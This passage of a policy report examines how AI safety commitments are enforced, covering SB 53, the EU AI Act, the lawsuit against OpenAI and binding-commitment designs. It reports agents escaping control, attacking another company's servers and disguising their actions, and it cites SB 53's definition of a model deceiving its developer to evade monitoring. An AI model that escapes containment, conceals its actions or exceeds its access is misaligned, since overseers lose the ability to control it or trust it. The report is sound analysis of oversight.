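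The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, directly requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that describes one way to meet this duty. A company that signs the code writes its own framework, sends it to the Commission's AI Office, and says in advance what level of risk it would accept. The code also names risks that every signatory must examine, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act.

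| Law | Who sets the standard? | May the company lower it? | Who verifies? | Enforcement in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company | Yes, with a published justification | The attorney general and the emergency office, mostly from what companies report | In force, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company | Yes, with a published justification | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Not yet, as the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
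| EU, AI Act and code of practice | The company, within duties set by the Act | Yes, but it must still reduce systemic risks enough to satisfy the Act | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | In force since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Tarn could rewrite its framework under any of these laws, but in the EU a weaker framework would not be a complete defence. If Tarn replaced its monthly filter tests with a yearly one, the AI Office could ask whether a yearly test was enough to control the risk. California could ask only whether Tarn had published its reasons honestly and then run the yearly test.

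The fines are also very different. With a turnover of $20 billion, Tarn could owe the EU as much as $600 million. A chance of about 19% of receiving that maximum fine would be enough to outweigh the $115 million Tarn gained by skipping its tests. In California, the fines would cancel out that gain only if Tarn committed at least 115 separate violations and paid the maximum for each.

That comparison makes the EU law look somewhat stronger than it is. By December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and regulators rarely impose the largest penalty they can. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risk is also broad, so Tarn could argue for years about whether its yearly test was adequate. A breach of a precise promise under SB 53 might be easier to prove, though the penalty would be smaller.

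### Why California's reporting rule missed the Hugging Face incident

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when the Hugging Face incident occurred. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

The threshold is high. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

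- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over 1 billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

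Nobody reported any deaths or injuries from the July incident, so only the last definition could plausibly have applied. METR's investigators found that some agents had disguised their actions, but someone would still have to judge whether the agents were trying to get around OpenAI's controls and whether the incident showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. If agents attack another company's servers openly and nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report it.

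OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, telling the public more than the reporting rule required. But a rule that depends on visible injury will not cover many near misses, which are often the best early warning that a safeguard is failing.

The threshold limits only the duty to report incidents. Even in its internal testing, OpenAI had to follow its published framework and avoid misleading people about it. The state could in principle have looked for a breach of those duties even though nobody had to file an incident report.

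Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that vetoing the earlier bill had been a mistake. After the incident, OpenAI also wanted a stronger law, and said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had originally opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request is evidence that companies don't always try to loosen their obligations. It also fits the incentives described earlier, because a law would place the same burden on OpenAI's rivals, while a voluntary promise would not.

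### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company and the foundation that controls it.

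The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the public nuisance law covers activities that harm or endanger the community at large. The page does not cite SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still become relevant to the case because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that break other laws.

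Broken commitments are an important part of the accusation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed signs that agents had already escaped. If a court agrees, OpenAI would have fallen short of a promise that was still in place, during internal testing, where outsiders can see very little.

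In the public nuisance claim, Bonta argues that the testing itself endangers the public, so the claim does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the testing as "unsafe experiments". Nuisance could be a more durable legal tool than either SB 53 or the rules on deception, because a company can reduce its exposure to those by promising less, but promising less does not make a dangerous test safe. However, the state has to show that the danger is real and serious enough, which is harder than comparing what a company wrote with what it did.

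OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions.

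The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, had praised the company for being forthcoming. The complaint and METR could both be right, since a company may share more with an evaluator it has invited than with an official who might sue it.

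Boone reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, adds that the state is asking for civil penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant. That is far below SB 53's maximum, but a court could count far more violations, for example by treating each misled customer separately. At 2,500 dollars each, 400 violations would equal the largest fine for one violation of SB 53, and 46,000 would cancel Tarn's gain of 115 million. ChatGPT has many millions of users, although judges have wide discretion over what counts as one violation.

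A court order could matter more than the money. If a judge required OpenAI to keep its test environments isolated and monitored, the company could not lift the requirement by publishing a new framework. But a binding order can also fail, as Facebook's privacy order did. No court has yet ruled on any of Bonta's allegations.

Nonprofit groups cannot sue under SB 53's penalty section, so they have turned to the Unfair Competition Law. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under that law (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property. The suit also raises the question of whether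 anyone should be developing such systems without better means of control, which framework laws leave to the companies to decide.

### What the state laws still lack

California's approach works only if someone can check what companies report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to verify it, but concludes that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. To check Tarn's claim that its filter works, the state would need people who could ask for the test results and repeat some of the tests. SB 53 requires Tarn to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it does not require an independent audit.

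The Carnegie writers say California also has to decide early how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort incident reports. If the state accepts mostly general frameworks, companies will have little reason to publish precise ones. Requiring detail could make "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" a serious charge. The wording of a framework can decide a case, as the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex showed in the law's second month.

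The report also calls on California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The obvious place to start is SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the Hugging Face incident. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three other definitions in the law, which concern the models and developers it covers. The legislature may therefore have to change the incident definition without a recommendation from the department.

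Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, now works at Anthropic, and Ball, who was an adviser, works at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined California's emergency office. Several of the recommendations would increase scrutiny of AI companies, and these moves don't make the recommendations wrong. The moves show how few people have the expertise that both regulators and developers need, which is one reason verification is hard to build.

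The Carnegie writers also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. SB 53 already requires large developers to manage the risks of models they use internally, including models that evade oversight. But it requires them to review their frameworks only once a year, and Anthropic changed its definition of its AI research threshold three times in the first seven months of 2026. A yearly review could easily come after a developer has already made an important decision.

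Finally, the laws may not last in their present form. CSIS notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and KPMG warns that some state laws could face challenges under a presidential order. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It lets California accept federal incident reporting in place of its own, but only if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The law has no similar safeguard for the duty to follow a published framework. If Congress replaced that duty with a weaker one, Tarn's promises in California could become voluntary again even if Tarn left its framework unchanged.

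## Ways to make a commitment last

California holds a company to its safety framework but lets the company rewrite it. How long a commitment lasts depends largely on who can release the company from it, and at present that is usually the company itself. Each design in the table would give someone else a say in whether Tarn is released, or make it harder for Tarn to break its commitment.

| Design | What it binds | Who can release the company | What a breach costs | How a breach would show | Has anyone tried it? |
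|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and outside consent for looser rules | The framework's text | The outside body | Bad publicity, or a fine if a law requires notice | Anyone can compare the versions | Only notice, redlines and reasons |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's directors | Apparently the founders and employees together | Directors may lose their seats | Briefings and outside reviews | Yes, at Anthropic |
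| Money in escrow (held by a third party) | Promises precise enough to check | The holder, on agreed terms | The deposit | A named checker | In mining |
| Insurance | Safeguards named in the policy | The insurer, at renewal | A higher premium or an unpaid claim | Inspections, or an accident | In nuclear power |
| Expiring approval | A product on sale | The regulator | Permission to sell | The company must report in order to renew | For some medicines |
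| Mutual promise | Every company that joins | Any rival that leaves | Rivals stop holding back | Rivals and shared evaluators | Partly, without penalties |
| Amodei's proposed law | Training, internal use and release | Lawmakers, or an agency that declines to act | A blocked model | Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic is trying parts of it |
| Licensed private regulators | Outcomes the government chooses | The regulator, within government limits | Permission to operate | The regulator's inspections | For lawyers, in a similar form |

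### Changing the rules in public

SB 53 lets a company publish a weaker framework and explain it up to 30 days later. A notice rule would make Tarn publish the change first and then wait before it takes effect. The wait should apply only to looser rules, since nobody gains from delaying an improvement. A change should count as looser if the new text permits anything the old text forbade, even if Tarn adds stricter rules at the same time. Anthropic made a mixed change of this kind in 2024, when it widened its exception for careless rivals while making other rules stricter.

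Publishing redlines and reasons for changes takes little effort, and Anthropic already does both for most small revisions. This helps outsiders object to a change but doesn't give anyone the power to block it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before making changes, but not to get its agreement. A small edit requiring the Trust's agreement to loosen the rules would make a large practical difference, because the Trust could then block those changes.

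A ban on changes shortly before a release is harder to design. If Tarn could not loosen its framework in the 60 days before any release, and it released four models a year, the ban would cover 240 days of the year. With a release every two months, Tarn could hardly ever correct a bad rule. A better rule would let Tarn change the text at any time but keep applying the old text to every model already in training. Such a rule would have held Claude Opus 4 to the security standard that Anthropic narrowed eight days before releasing the model in May 2025.

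### A looser filter two weeks before a release

Suppose Tarn's framework requires its biology filter to block 99% of a fixed set of 2,000 dangerous requests, so at most 20 may get through. Tarn plans to release Tarn-6 on 15 June. On 1 June the filter blocks only 97%, letting 60 through, and Tarn wants to lower the requirement to 95%.

Under SB 53 alone, Tarn could adopt the new rule on 1 June, release the model two weeks later, and explain the change by 1 July. If loosening a rule also required 30 days' notice and an outside panel's consent, Tarn could publish a redline on 1 June and say that the old filter blocks too many vaccine researchers, but the new rule could not take effect before 1 July.

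The panel asks when Tarn learned about the problem. Tarn produces complaints from January, long before it knew how Tarn-6 would score, which suggests that the reason is genuine. But the panel finds that 40 of the 60 requests that got through have nothing to do with vaccines, so it agrees to a narrower change. Researchers whose identity and employer Tarn has checked may use the looser filter from 1 July, and everyone else keeps the old one.

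Tarn can still release on 15 June if it tightens the filter to 99% for all users, which would annoy some of them, or it can wait 16 days. Waiting would cost about 44 million dollars at the rate used in the earlier examples, where six weeks of delay cost 115 million. Tarn will probably tighten the filter.

This rule would not help if Tarn left the text unchanged but decided that half of the 2,000 requests were not "dangerous". The panel would also need the power to decide, before a release, what the framework means. No such body existed in February 2026, when OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether a safeguard applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

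### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but as its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, this legal form does not make its directors answerable to the public. The company designed the trust to fill that gap. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its five trustees have expertise in subjects such as AI safety and may not directly hold Anthropic's stock.

Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly, which matters because trustees cannot request a review of a problem they don't know about. None of these powers lets the trust stop a release directly. If the board ignored a damning review, the trustees' main remedy would be to elect different directors, and the model could be released before they did.

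The trust is also only as durable as the rules for changing it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways the trust could be amended at the time. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time, because commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

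AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) calls the investors' power a "kill switch" and the key difference from OpenAI's structure, but also reports on a legal paper that considers Anthropic's model better. The two sides disagree because critics worried about safety fear investors who want faster returns, while a company's backers fear trustees whom nobody can remove.

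Anthropic changed this balance when it went public in November. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects, and that public shareholders have almost no control. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

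If that is right, impatient shareholders are less of a threat to Anthropic's commitments than they were. But the founders also run the company, so the trust offers less protection if they want to weaken a promise themselves. They would still have to persuade the employees, some of whom joined because of its safety commitments. The founders' special control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. The trust would then matter much more, though Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

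OpenAI's structure has a different weakness, because the attorneys general who imposed its conditions can agree to change them. Fortune quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask for changes if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

### Contracts, deposits and expiry dates

If Tarn writes its monthly filter test into a contract with a hospital, Tarn can't stop testing without the hospital's agreement, and the hospital can sue if it does. But the hospital might readily agree to drop a test for biological weapons in return for a discount. A government department that buys Tarn's services would be a better partner, because it has a reason to care about people who are not Tarn's customers.

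Tarn could also put money in escrow and lose it if a named checker found a breach. In the earlier example with two years until the next gate, Tarn's gain from skipping its tests exceeded the value of its reputation by about 41.5 million dollars. With a 50% chance of getting caught, a deposit of 83 million would offset that difference. If Tarn skipped the tests secretly and lost its reputation only if someone found out, the deposit would have to be about 157 million. The deposit should also rise with revenue, or it would soon be too small to deter a fast-growing company.

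American coal companies post bonds before they dig and get the money back after restoring the land. A similar deposit from an AI developer would suit only precise promises, because an inspector can see whether grass has grown on a hillside but would find it much harder to judge whether testing was "adequate". Any forfeited money should go to someone other than the inspector, who would otherwise profit from finding a breach.

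An insurer has a reason to keep checking, since it pays if something goes wrong. It can inspect Tarn's filter every year and charge more if the filter has got worse. But insurers rely on records of past losses, and AI has caused too few catastrophes so far to provide them. Insurers also limit what they will pay, so insurance is more likely to help maintain safeguards against data leaks than those against biological weapons. The American nuclear industry covers very large losses partly by making every reactor operator contribute after a serious accident at any plant. This gives operators a financial reason to care about each other's safety, which AI developers mostly lack.

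A one-year approval lapses unless Tarn shows that Tarn-4's filter still works, whereas a permanent one stands until the regulator notices that the filter has decayed and builds a case. The European Union authorises some medicines for a year at a time while the company completes its trials. However, a busy regulator may renew everything automatically. A regulator reluctant to switch off a widely used model could renew Tarn-4 for existing customers only.

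### Promises that depend on rivals

Tarn could promise six weeks of outside testing before each release, starting on the day its rival Moss and three other developers sign the same promise. A delay puts Tarn at less of a disadvantage when its competitors delay too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of promise might be enough to move the industry from racing to restraint.

When companies agree to delay their products, the rules for leaving the agreement matter as much as the rules for joining. If one company's departure immediately frees the others, the least committed member can end the agreement. If the others have to wait 90 days, they have time to persuade it to return, but they fall behind in the meantime. Members would also need evaluators with enough access to every company to detect cheating. Competition law is another obstacle, since regulators are usually suspicious of rivals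 who agree to delay products.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated some stronger safeguards as conditional. GovAI explains that the company will adopt them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost. Under that promise, a rival's behaviour can only raise Anthropic's standard, which is the opposite of how a marginal-risk clause works. But even if every company made the same promise, one would still have to adopt a better safeguard before the others had anything to match.

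As an informal first step, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem like a good fit.

The largest recent joint commitment had few of these features. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

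On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before going further. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that the proposal specifies no government role or means of enforcement.

### What Amodei wants Congress to require

In early 2026, GovAI argued that if Anthropic really could not act alone, it should push harder for laws that bound every developer. Amodei's November essay does this to a substantial degree. Under its proposals, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would also test the models.

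Every frontier company would also have to admit evaluators and give them roughly the same access as an employee, so they could check that safeguards worked as described. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares these evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside banks. Evaluators inside Tarn could notice that it had stopped its monthly filter test long before any outsider did. Anthropic already has such evaluators, but it could ask them to leave. A legal requirement would prevent that.

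The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In June, the Commerce Department did something close to that when it forced his company to withdraw two models without publishing its reasons. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

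Amodei would slow development by blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power used for research because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, prefers the computing limit. His approach has an advantage in durability because an inspector can measure computing power, whereas companies have repeatedly redefined capability thresholds or argued about whether a model had crossed them.

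### A waiting period for stronger models

Amodei's most unusual proposal is that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Suppose the developer Tarn finishes Tarn-7 on 1 March. Until at least the end of April, its engineers could test Tarn-7 and study its safety, but they would have to keep using Tarn-6 to develop Tarn-8. The wait would not by itself stop Tarn from selling Tarn-7. An agency could later make the wait much longer.

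Anthropic has promised, "as an experiment", to wait 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" in research aimed at making future models more capable (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic decides which models and which research count, and it can end the experiment at any time. The waiting period is precise, though, and evaluators could check the company's usage logs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

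Two estimates suggest that the effect would be modest:

| Wait | Lifland's estimated delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Gould and Bostock's estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) attributes the small effect to research continuing with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Gould and Bostock compare the result with Amodei's hope that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two".

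Häggström finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Lifland would also like a longer wait but thinks even the short one is worth having, partly as practice. His group used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. A delay can be expensive for the company and still do little to slow AI down. It may be more useful for the work done in the meantime, since Amodei says the six-week delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security problems.

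No legislature has adopted the full set of proposals. Even if Congress did, an agency under a later president could choose never to use its power to block models, which would weaken the commitment without any change to the law.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that suit it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A business that builds many small custom models cannot spread the cost of an audit over billions of dollars in sales, as a company with one family of models can.

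Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. Lawmakers could also exempt small companies, as California did by applying most of SB 53 only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei's proposals are mostly about frontier companies in any case.

The charge fits some proposals better than others. Requiring audits and permission to train could keep new competitors out, but a waiting period mainly delays whichever company has just built a much stronger model and gives its rivals time to catch up. A company that wanted rules for its own protection would probably also ask for relief from lawsuits and state laws. Amodei opposes both kinds of relief, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than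 a ceiling".

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported in September that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Amodei wants both. A company cannot escape liability by rewriting its safety framework, but liability does little about skipped tests.

### Regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in regulation. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum failure rate for filters, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI developer would have to hire one. The regulators would write the detailed rules and inspect their clients, and the government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short.

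Private regulators could make it easier to keep commitments both firm and flexible. If Tarn found that a test was useless, its regulator could replace the test within weeks, without waiting for a legislature, but Tarn could not drop it alone. Private regulators could also pay enough to hire people who understand the technology. England and Wales regulate lawyers in a similar way, with a public board overseeing several specialised regulators.

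Tarn might choose the most lenient regulator, much as polluting plants in Gujarat benefited from auditors they chose and paid. The problem could be worse in AI because there are so few leading developers. If Tarn were one of a regulator's two clients, it could threaten to take away half of the regulator's income. The government could assign each company a regulator and recheck a sample of the regulators' work. But this would reduce the competition that the proposal depends on, and would require many of the experts the government had hoped to do without.

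### The cost of binding too tightly

A commitment that is hard to change may lock in a mistake. In their Carnegie report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues describe this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies while delay leaves people exposed. Anthropic dropped its plan to specify safeguards two levels ahead partly because it had come to consider this "overly rigid". An outside body that can release a company from a bad rule reduces the danger if it answers quickly. But it may refuse too often, because people will blame it if a change it allowed leads to disaster and rarely thank it for a useful one.

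Companies may also promise less if they are penalized for breaking promises. Suppose Tarn has voluntarily promised to test its filter every month but does so only half the time, which gives six tests a year. If breaking the promise would cost it an $83 million deposit, its lawyers might advise it to promise only four tests a year. Tarn would then keep its promise but test less often. Outsiders would at least know when the tests took place, but the filter might be no safer.

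Tarn would have less reason to weaken its promise if it bound itself one model at a time. It could agree to run the monthly test for as long as it sells Tarn-4, and stay free to write different rules for Tarn-7. By the time it releases Tarn-4, it knows what the test costs and whether it works, so it takes little risk. Schools and hospitals that stayed with Tarn-4 would keep the test's protection after most of Tarn's engineers had moved on to newer models.
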